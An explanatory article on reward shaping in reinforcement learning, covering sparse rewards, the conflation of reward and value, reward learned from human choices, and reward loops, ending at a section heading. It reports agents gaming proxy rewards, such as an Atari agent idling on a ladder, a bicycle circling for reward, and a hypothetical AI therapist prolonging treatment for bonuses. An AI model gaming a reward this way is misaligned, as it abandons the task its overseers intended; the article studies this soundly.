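# How rewarding intermediate states can trap reinforcement learning agents short of the goal

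## Why designers add rewards for intermediate states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The designer supplies a numerical reward after each action, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and robots that walk. Often the goal comes only after a long series of actions, and an untrained program may never get that far. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for states along the way, such as getting near a ball or staying upright, a practice called reward shaping. It can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also produce a program that collects the small rewards without ever reaching the goal.

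### The basic terms, in one small maze

A simple example is a maze with ten junctions in a row between the entrance and the exit. At each junction, one branch leads to the next junction (or, from the tenth, to the exit) and the other leads to a dead end, which ends the attempt. The learner is the *agent*. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the junction where it stands, and an *action* is a choice open to it there, left or right. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so even an untrained agent that in effect tosses a fair coin at every junction has a policy, though a poor one.

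To get the agent out of the maze, the designer gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. This is the *task reward*, which expresses what the designer wants the agent to achieve. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the tenth action adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return from the first junction. If the maze has several routes out, discounting gives shorter routes a higher return.

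The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy, so it changes with the policy. For an agent that always turns the right way, the tenth junction has a value of 1 and the first a value of 0.39. For the coin-tosser, those values are 0.5 and about 0.0004. A state that is valuable to an expert can therefore be nearly worthless to a beginner, and a designer who considers a state promising is usually thinking of its value to an expert.

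Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for reaching the sixth junction, halfway along. This added reward is a *shaping term*. The agent trains on the *shaped reward*, which is the task reward plus the shaping term. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as replacing the reward function R with R + F and leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. According to Laud, shaping succeeds when the new problem is easier to learn and the policy that was best before is still best.

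### Why the exit alone teaches so little

A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like the 1 at the exit, is a *sparse reward*. The coin-tosser makes all ten turns correctly with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Until that happens, every episode returns 0 whichever turns the agent took, so the learning algorithm has no data that favors one turn over another. More than a third of such agents would go through their first 1,000 episodes without a success. With twenty junctions instead of ten, the probability of success drops to about one in a million per episode.

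The reward at the sixth junction shortens the wait. The coin-tosser gets there about once in 32 episodes. Once it has learned those five turns, it again has a one-in-32 chance of making the five remaining turns to the exit. The total wait is therefore about 64 episodes instead of about 1,024, ignoring the extra episodes the agent needs to learn each set of turns reliably. If the designer rewards every junction, the wait falls to about two episodes per junction.

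*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) turns this reasoning into a theory built around the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. In the bare maze the horizon is ten. A reward at the halfway point cuts it to five, and a reward at every junction cuts it to one. The paper analyses a simple algorithm that samples every policy within the horizon and keeps the best. The experience this algorithm needs grows exponentially with the horizon. It also depends on how many states a good policy visits, but not on the total number of states. If every action has a certain outcome and each state offers two actions, a horizon of ten means comparing up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, while a horizon of five means comparing up to 32. The proof covers only this purpose-built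 algorithm, but a brief experiment suggests that a shorter horizon also speeds up Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

A shaping term shortens the horizon only if it is accurate, meaning that the nearby rewards favor the same action as the distant goal would. A reward for reaching a junction on the wrong path gives the agent feedback that is quick but wrong.

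Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish spatial sparsity, where few behaviours earn a reward, from temporal sparsity, where the reward comes only after many actions. They built a model in which they could vary the two separately. An agent makes a series of moves and earns a reward based on how close it ends up to a target, minus a penalty for effort. It learns by policy gradient, a family of methods that make actions more likely in proportion to how much their reward exceeds the average.

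Rare reward slowed learning more than late reward did. Far from the target, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance. By Vastola and Rajan's formula, an agent that starts five effective target-widths away needs more than fifty times as long as one that starts four away. Under their standard assumptions, the time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the agent moves in, but not with the number of moves. Late reward only added a comparatively short second phase, in which an agent that could already hit the target straightened its path. Designers can also reduce the slowdown without shaping. When Vastola and Rajan widened the agent's random exploration to match its distance from the target, the fifty-fold difference fell to about two-fold.

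The maze is consistent with Vastola and Rajan's result. Doubling its length made success a thousand times rarer, but it also shrank the share of behaviours that reach the exit, because every turn has to be right. In their model only the sum of the moves counts, so a later move can make up for a bad one. They do not claim that the result holds everywhere, because their agent's actions never affect the target's behaviour and it learns each time step's move with separate parameters. Still, the result suggests that a distant goal is hard to learn mainly because an untrained agent seldom reaches it by luck, and a good shaping term makes lucky successes more common.

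Designers still face the problem at much larger scales. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which surveys methods that adjust the added reward during training, lists sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

### From animal training to robots

The idea of rewarding intermediate states came from animal training. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. No pigeon does this by chance, so a trainer who gave food only for the finished act would never get to give any. The trainer instead rewards successive approximations to it. The word "shaping", the name for this technique, first appeared in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", according to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting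 Zoo Sheep*, a study of the same technique in zoo animals.

*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides for a course at Brown University, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet on command, then for going in and approaching the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The standard rises at each stage, so a dog that has learned to pick up the slippers no longer gets a reward for just walking into the closet.

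Researchers applied the idea to robots in the 1990s. Gullapalli and Barto used it in 1992 to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. Dorigo and Colombetti used it to pass a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, trained a group of mobile robots to forage. Besides rewards for reaching subgoals, Mataric used "progress estimators", which rewarded or penalised a robot depending on whether it was getting measurably closer to a particular goal. In a noisy world a robot sometimes succeeds by accident. Besides speeding up learning, step-by-step feedback makes the learning algorithm less likely to credit whatever the robot was doing at the time. Later in the decade, Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping to teach a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal.

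The dog's owner watches the dog and keeps changing what earns a reward, but Laud and DeJong point out that robot designers often fixed the extra rewards before the agent had any experience. Parr doubts that constant adjustment is practical or desirable with robots, which seems a fair worry for long automated training runs. But if the rewards are fixed, the robot keeps being rewarded for reaching an intermediate state, the equivalent of the dog's closet, after it has learned to get there.

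A fixed shaping term also locks in whatever the designer believed when writing it. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe shaping as a way to build "prior beliefs" about the final policy into the learner. Such beliefs can be wrong, so when Laud and DeJong taught a simulated two-legged machine to walk, they varied the accuracy of the prior knowledge and measured both the speed of learning and the final performance. In the maze, the 0.1 at the sixth junction reflects the designer's belief that this junction lies on the way out. If the designer misread the map, the agent still gets 0.1 for going to the wrong place. The learning algorithm receives only the number, not the reasoning behind it, so it cannot discount a reward based on a mistake.

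### Sutton and Barto's advice

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend that the reward express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, but not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board, even though strong players do both. If the program is also rewarded for captures, it may find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Sutton and Barto suggest putting the designer's knowledge of how to reach the goal into the agent's starting policy or starting estimates of value, where later experience can overwrite it.

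Rewarding only success is good advice when an untrained agent sometimes succeeds by accident. A chess program that plays against a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, so even a terrible player gets some wins to learn from. But an agent moving at random through a large maze rarely reaches the exit, and an untrained robot rarely completes a long manipulation task. The less often an agent succeeds by accident, the harder it is to learn from a reward for success alone, so designers who know the advice still add shaping terms, which reward intermediate states. Some use potential-based shaping, a restricted form described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which leaves the best policy unchanged.

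### Wrong optimum and local optimum

Laud's two conditions for successful shaping point to two different ways for it to fail.

If the added reward changes which policy is best, it can create a *wrong optimum*, in which the policy that earns the most shaped reward fails the task. In Parr's example, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball as well as for scoring "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

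In the other failure, completing the task would still earn the most reward, but the agent stops improving before it learns to do so. It has reached a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would earn more. For example, a maze agent that has learned the way to a side room worth 0.1 may keep going there. Changing any one turn loses the 0.1, and the agent receives the reward of 1 at the exit only if it makes all ten correct turns.

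Only the maze agent is stuck in a local optimum, though writers often use the term for both cases because both agents keep collecting a small reward and ignore the goal. The soccer robot has already found the best policy for its reward, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner, so its designer has to change the reward. The maze agent would earn more reward by reaching the exit, so its designer can keep the reward and improve the learning, for example by making the agent explore more widely or by starting some episodes close to the exit. To tell the two cases apart, a designer can compare the shaped return of the behaviour the agent has settled into with the shaped return of completing the task. If completing the task would earn less, more exploration won't fix the problem.

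## How paying for a useful state makes it a goal of its own

A designer writing a shaping term can be wrong about a state, or can be right about it but reward it incorrectly. The second mistake is harder to catch because checking the designer's belief about the state won't reveal it.

### Four errors behind a misleading reward

Suppose the exit of the maze now has a door, and the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for holding a key that lies in a side room. The simplest error, as with the misread map, is to believe that the key opens the door when it fits no door in the maze.

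The key might also help only sometimes. If the door needs a key in half of the episodes and is already open in the rest, fetching the key is a detour whenever the door is open, but the agent still gets its 0.1 reward. A casual check can miss the mistake of assuming that the key always helps, because agents that escape often do hold the key. Captures in Sutton and Barto's chess example are similar in that they usually help, but not always.

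In another case, the agent always needs the key, but the door is twenty turns further on, and an agent that has learned to fetch the key is still very unlikely to reach the door by chance. The reward correctly identifies a necessary step, but the designer has to supply more guidance or better exploration for the rest of the route.

A designer may also reward a useful state as if it were the goal. Suppose an agent always needs a key to leave a maze and knows the way to the door, but the designer gives it 0.1 for every step on which it holds the key. Without discounting, an agent that stands still with the key for 100 steps collects 10, while one that walks straight out collects 1 for the exit and a few tenths on the way. Standing still is therefore the best policy, even though the designer was right that the key is useful. This wrong optimum comes from the reward rule, so a better map of the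 maze would not remove it.

### Value written down as reward

The designer knew the key's value, which is the return an agent can expect once it has the key, but wrote it down as a reward, which the agent collects just for being in the state. Value and reward differ roughly as the price of a house differs from its rent. The price reflects all the rent the house will bring in, so it would be far too much to pay every month.

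*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this mistake *conflation* of reward and value. It explains the mistake using *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, and *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. In the opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

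Their definition compares three functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The true reward r expresses what the person wants. The value function V* gives the value of each state to an agent that acts as well as possible. The proxy reward r̂ ("r-hat") is what the agent actually trains on. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are a positive number c, a constant k and a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

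c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

Apart from scale and a constant, the proxy is a weighted mix of reward and value. The weight on value, β, is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 1, the designer rewards only value. The formula includes c and k because, in the endless tasks that Marklund and colleagues study, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each does not change which policy is best.

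Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that conflation can do serious damage. They built it to refute a possibility they raise themselves, that rewarding the agent for being in states people value might just encourage it to go about the task as a person would.

### The three-state example

The example has three states in a row. The agent starts in the *common state*, which gives a reward of 0. The middle state is the instrumental goal, which gives −1, and the last is the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M. In each state, the agent chooses between "move" and "stay".

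Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. From the middle state, "move" always takes it to the goal, and "stay" keeps it where it is. From the goal it always returns to the common state, where it has to wait again. The task has no final step, so Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step instead of its return over an episode.

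With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. Each cycle averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.186 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the middle state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

If the designer replaces the −1 at the middle state with x and changes nothing else, staying there earns x per step and cycling earns (20 + x)/102. Staying earns more when x exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198. So a reward at the middle state one hundredth the size of the reward at the goal is enough to make the agent stop there. Stopping there maximizes the proxy reward but earns the lowest possible true reward.

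A designer could easily write a number that large, because the middle state is valuable. In a task without an end, a state's value measures how much more total reward an agent will collect by starting there instead of in another state. Starting in the middle state instead of the common state saves an average of 100 steps of waiting, each worth 0.186, for a gain of 18.63. Starting at the goal gains 19.81. The table also includes a proxy with a degree of conflation of 0.1, shifted so that the common state stays at 0.

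| | Common state | Middle state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value V*, relative to the common state | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 |
| Proxy r̂ with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |
| Share of time under the best policy for r | 100/102 | 1/102 | 1/102 |

The proxy barely changes the goal's reward, which is still far higher than any other state's. But staying in the middle state now earns 0.96 per step, while cycling earns about 0.21. With these values of M and ε, the agent gets stuck once β passes roughly 0.061. For large M and small ε, the threshold is close to 1/M + ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes more rewarding and harder to get back to.

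Theorem 1 generalizes this result. For any degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this in the extended version of the paper, using conditions that are easy to work with but much stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1, the conditions require M to exceed 900, although the table shows the same failure at M = 20.

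They also explain the result geometrically. In the long run, a policy spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and its average reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by those shares. All possible ways of dividing time among three states form a triangle, with one corner for each state. The divisions that an agent can achieve form a sliver along the side opposite the goal's corner, because no policy spends more than 1/102 of its time at the goal. The sliver's three corners correspond to staying in the common state, staying in the middle state and cycling.

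In this picture, a reward function is a direction, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver furthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the goal, so the best policy is the cycling corner, which is the highest. But the sliver is so flat that the cycling corner is barely higher than the others, and tilting the direction even slightly towards the middle state makes the middle corner the furthest. Mixing value into the reward tilts it this way because the middle state's value is nearly as high as the goal's.

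### When a small error becomes a severe one

Marklund and colleagues attribute the example's high sensitivity to two properties. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Others have high value, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes, but their true reward is well below average.

The first property matters because, if the agent never had to wait in the common state (ε = 1), a cycle would take three steps, and staying in the middle state would earn more than cycling only if that state's reward were above 10. Even a proxy made up entirely of value would then do no harm, since cycling would earn 6.67 per step under it and staying would earn 6.33. The second property matters just as much, because if the agent had to leave the middle state after one step, it could collect the misplaced reward only once per cycle, on its way to the goal.

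Many ordinary tasks have both properties, because finishing the task usually ends the episode. The maze agent can leave through the exit only once per episode but can hold the key on every step. Hand-written reward functions often let an agent collect the same reward repeatedly, and the next section covers these loops.

Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example from therapy. In exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a patient resists the urge to wash their hands for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer periods. An AI therapist whose reward included a bonus for each short abstention could get the most reward by asking for short abstentions indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and the bonuses stop. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the system would then settle on some other intermediate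 step.

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mix of reward and value. The example proves that slight conflation can be disastrous but doesn't show how often it is.

### Rewards learned from human choices

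In the cases so far, a designer has written the reward by hand. When a task is hard to describe in a formula, designers often have an algorithm learn the reward from people instead. In the approach that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a reward function that would explain many such choices. The designer never has to say how useful a particular state is, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

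The fitting requires an assumption about how people choose, usually that they compare *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards earned within each clip. Under this model, if one clip's partial return is 2 higher than the other's, the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

People probably don't choose this way. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) imagines two clips of a robot in a grid with a treasure in one corner. Neither clip reaches the treasure, so both partial returns are zero and the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. A person would surely pick the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure. In tests on human choices, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the change in the value of the agent's state over a clip carried information about people's preferences that partial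 return did not capture. Most work on learning from such choices has still assumed partial return, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes an alternative.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward earned in the clip plus the reward they expect to follow from its last state. A chess player who cares only about winning will still like a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen, because the capture makes a win more likely.

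Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues covers the case where people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. Suppose each comparison shows two different moves from the same starting state. That state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on which of the two arrival states has the higher value. Because the algorithm has no separate term for value, it can match the choices only by giving the arrival states rewards that differ by exactly as much as their values do. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which is conflation with β = 1.

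Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays in the middle state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/100, that threshold is about 1.01, and a trip to the goal is worth making only if M is above 1. So in almost every case where the person wants the agent to reach the goal, the agent stops one step short. At M = 20, staying gives a learned reward of 18.63 per step, while cycling gives 0.38.

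Both theorems assume comparisons of single moves. With longer clips, the algorithm recovers some blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues state that severe misalignment still results. This is plausible, given how little conflation Theorem 1 requires, but Theorem 3 does not prove it.

### What happened in the Atari games

Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents trained on the output of a neural network called the *reward model*, which learned from choices between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most versions of the experiment, the agents also learned from recordings of an expert player.

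Normally the reward model kept learning from new choices as the agent improved. In one test, Ibarz and colleagues took a reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained the usual way. The reward it got from the model climbed while its game score collapsed.

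In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues see the ladder case as their example occurring in practice. The top rung has high value and the agent can stay on it indefinitely, but completing the level ends the game.

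The behaviour fits, but human foresight probably did not cause it. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that chose between clips by game score, and a program like that does not anticipate anything. The frozen models seem to come from those runs, since Ibarz and colleagues took the best of several, and they had only one run per game with human judges. (Van Roy's notes present the ladder as a product of human choices and credit it to the 2017 study, but Marklund and colleagues trace the image to a video from Ibarz and colleagues.)

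Ibarz and colleagues offer another explanation. Their reward models were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward. If clips that include picking up the key also tend to include the ladder, the model may well assign some of the key's reward to the ladder. The agent is still rewarded for a state that only leads to the points, but because the model mistimes the reward.

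The runs with human judges are better evidence that people's expectations can end up in the reward. Ibarz and colleagues told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors apparently looked further ahead. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which led to what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

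Human judges did clearly worse than the score-based program in those three games, although simple labelling mistakes also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge. In most of the other games the two did about equally well. The humans did better in Beamrider, which Ibarz and colleagues think was probably because the judges shaped the reward helpfully. Human feedback therefore does not always lead to conflation.

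Ibarz and colleagues also found that exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model. While people kept judging new clips, they could mark down a bad habit as soon as it became common, just as the dog owner can stop giving treats for entering the closet. People whose choices reflect a state's value do less damage if they can change their minds once the agent starts to loiter there.

### When a similar confusion does little harm

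*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar mistake and reaches a much milder conclusion. It also examines an algorithm that wrongly assumes people judge clips by partial return, but it supposes that they judge by *regret*, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

The regret of a single action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and then acting optimally. The action's *advantage* is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. When people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it learns the advantage and uses it as a reward.

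If the algorithm learns the advantage exactly, this mistake leaves the best policies unchanged. An agent can receive at most 0 on any step, so no policy can total more than 0. The policies that total 0 are exactly those that take a best action in every state, and these are the best policies for the task. The mistaken reward can also speed up learning, because the next reward shows whether the agent chose well. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon is one. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 small grid tasks and found that it learned faster from a learned advantage function than from the true reward.

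The three-state example shows why this does not contradict Theorem 3. An agent in the middle state earns 18.63 for every step it stays when the reward is value, but when the reward is advantage, it loses 1.19 for every step it stays and nothing by moving on. Value depends on where the agent is, whereas advantage depends on how its latest action changed its prospects, and staying in a promising state does not improve them. Potential-based shaping, which a later section covers, uses the same idea.

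The two papers differ in two assumptions. First, a judge who uses regret adjusts for the starting state, so a clip gets no credit for beginning in a good one, while a judge who uses bootstrapped return does not make this adjustment. Second, Knox and colleagues let the learned reward depend on both the state and the action, while Marklund and colleagues let it depend only on the state.

The form of the reward matters. In Theorem 2, both clips start from the same state, so any allowance for the starting position cancels out. If the moves are also deterministic, judges who use regret would make the same choices as judges who use bootstrapped return, and a reward attached only to states would still turn into value. Such a reward is the same whether the agent has just arrived in a state or has been there for an hour, so it cannot reward arriving and penalise lingering.

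Knox and colleagues' reassuring result is also fragile, because it requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, a condition that a learned approximation will not meet exactly. People's choices between clips of equal length can't correct this error when it shifts every score equally, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged. If the scores come out too high, the agent may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it without ever finishing, while scores that are too low may lead it to end the episode when it should continue.

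To test this, Knox and colleagues did 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, using simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, whether the loop with the highest total reward had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which agent did better. Including comparisons that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is 0 at every step, only partly corrected the scores. Knox and colleagues caution against taking their results as a reason to trust the partial-return assumption.

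The result also depends on people having true beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person who approves of a robot's moves into the left wall of a grid because they think it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If the algorithm learns advantages from these choices and uses them as rewards, the robot will keep pushing against the wall. Using advantages instead of values avoids rewarding a useful state as an end in itself, but it doesn't correct for people's mistaken beliefs about which states are useful.

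### Separating reward from value in the data

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to fit two functions to people's choices, one for reward and one for value, and then train the agent on the reward function alone. They tested it on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and come out on the far side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, even though they made different choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 squares. Learning was faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state, because the expected future was then the same for both and cancelled out.

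The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that separating reward from value is possible in principle. With real people, some value will probably get mixed into the reward, and Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult. In an environment like the three-state example, even a small amount of value in the reward is enough to trap the agent short of the goal.

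Another option is to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge clips by partial return or by regret, whichever the algorithm assumed. Showing people the calculated quantities worked well but requires knowing the reward in advance. Teaching them the rule beforehand also worked well, but when they had to apply it to a new task, the training failed for one of the two rules, possibly because it tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller, less consistent effect.

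Most training of language models on human preferences has so far avoided this problem because it treats a whole reply as a single action. The agent has no later state to linger in, so the same reply scores highest on reward, value and advantage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the differences between these three measures to matter once models train on longer sequences of decisions. They also matter when designers reward the separate steps of a model's reasoning, which a later section covers.

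## Rewards that make circling better than finishing

An agent that stands still with the key is in the shortest possible loop, because each step returns it to the same state and earns the same reward again. Most loops are longer. A robot can drive away from a target and back, or drop a ball and pick it up again. If the shaping term rewards each return as new progress, the agent can keep collecting that reward until the episode ends. This is probably the most common way for a shaping term to create a wrong optimum.

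### The loop condition

Without discounting, an agent can earn more by circling than by finishing whenever a series of moves returns it to the state it started from with a positive total shaped reward, L. If reaching the goal earns a reward G and ends the episode, n laps earn nL, which is more than G once n exceeds G/L. A larger G only raises the number of laps needed. Circling doesn't forfeit G either, because the agent can still reach the goal after each lap. Finishing now earns G, finishing after one lap earns G + L, and finishing after two earns G + 2L, so the agent always earns more by putting off finishing for another lap.

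Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of the work of Ng and colleagues includes a small example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just past the last one. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move toward the goal, so a move forward now has a reward of 2, while a move back still has a reward of −1.

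A bicycle one move short of the goal can finish and earn 100, or it can move back and then forward again, which earns −1 + 2 = 1 and returns it to the same position. After 101 round trips it has earned 101, and it can still finish and earn the 100.

The designer was right that each move forward brings the bicycle closer, but wrong to let it keep the 3 after it moved back. Subtracting 3 for each move back would turn the round trip into a loss of 2, and potential-based shaping, which a later section covers, generalises this repair. Any bonus below 2 would also have worked here, because the two moves of a round trip carry a total penalty of 2, which would leave the loop with a negative total.

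Parr's general rule for the undiscounted case is that the shaping term should add up to zero around every loop. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long visual tasks, proves a version of this for rewards based on a progress score. The rewards add up to zero around every loop if and only if each reward is a function of the new score minus the same function of the old score. Giving the score itself as the reward at every step fails this test, for the same reason that rewarding every step with the key does.

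### Discounting and time limits

Discounting lowers the value of the goal reward the longer the agent takes to reach it. If a lap takes k steps and L is now the lap's discounted reward, finishing after the lap is worth L + γᵏG, while finishing at once is worth G. The lap is worth taking only if L is greater than (1 − γᵏ)G, the value lost by delaying the goal reward. If one lap is worth taking, so is the next, because the agent is back in the same position.

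For the bicycle beside the goal, circling forever is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). This is about 49 when γ = 0.99, so the bicycle should finish and take the 100, but about 499 when γ = 0.999, so it should circle. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.995. The value of circling is roughly the loop's average reward per step, 0.5, times 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. Circling is therefore better once the agent looks more than about 200 steps ahead.

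The chance of an accident works like a discount. In the undiscounted case, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches an end state, which strictly rules out a bicycle that circles forever. Suppose instead that the bicycle has a fixed chance of falling after each move, and that a fall ends the episode at no further cost. A chance of one in 100 has the same effect as γ = 0.99, and one in 1,000 the same effect as γ = 0.999. An agent that falls often should therefore head for the goal, but once it learns to fall rarely, it should circle. This means a reward that looked safe early in training can later become a trap.

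A time limit also caps what an agent can earn by circling. With a limit of 100 moves, circling until time runs out earns 50, which is less than the prize. With a limit of 1,000, it earns 500, which is more. But an agent that can observe the time remaining can circle and still collect the prize. Under the 100-move limit, it can make 49 round trips and finish on move 99, for a total of 149. It then reaches the goal as late as it can, although the designer wanted a fast ride.

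Heavy discounting can also keep an agent from the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with no bonuses. The agent is five moves from the goal, and those moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It can also push against a wall behind its starting position, which costs 1 each time and gets it nowhere. Without discounting, the trip costs 15 and pushing forever costs an infinite amount, so the best policy is to go to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip costs about 11.4 and pushing forever costs only 10, so the best policy is to stay at the wall. Raising the factor to 0.95 fixes this, since the trip then costs about 13 and pushing forever costs 20. But a factor closer to 1 also makes a loop with positive reward more attractive, so a designer worried about both problems has to check the numbers for the particular task.

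### The bicycle that rode around its starting point

The small example simplifies a real experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), which estimates the value of each action from the agent's experience. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, because they believed this was a step to reaching it, but they "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

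If the goal is far away, a bicycle on such a circle is heading towards it for about half of each lap. It collects the reward as it gets 40 to 100 metres closer, then loses that distance without penalty. Some retellings misplace the centre of the circle. *ELLA* (2021), which proposes a shaping method for agents that follow instructions, has the bicycle circling the goal. The bicycle would then stay at the same distance from the goal and receive no reward for getting closer. Parr's slides make a different mistake, describing the added reward as one for balancing.

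Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal. They remarked that the reward function "actually rewarded" circling, so a loop with positive reward existed, and the reward was faulty in the way the small example describes. It is less clear whether the circling they saw was a wrong optimum. An agent collects the reward all the time when it rides straight for the goal, but only half the time when it circles. With any discounting, a capable agent would earn more from this reward by riding most of the way to the goal and circling there.

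The bicycle may have circled at the start because it had not yet learned to ride straight, which would make its behaviour a local optimum. Parr mentions another possibility, that the bicycle risked falling if it turned towards the goal. If that risk was large enough, staying on the circle could have been the best policy. The published remark fits either explanation. In both cases the designers were right to suspect the reward, because better learning would only have moved the circling closer to the goal unless the reward for arriving outweighed the reward for circling.

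### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

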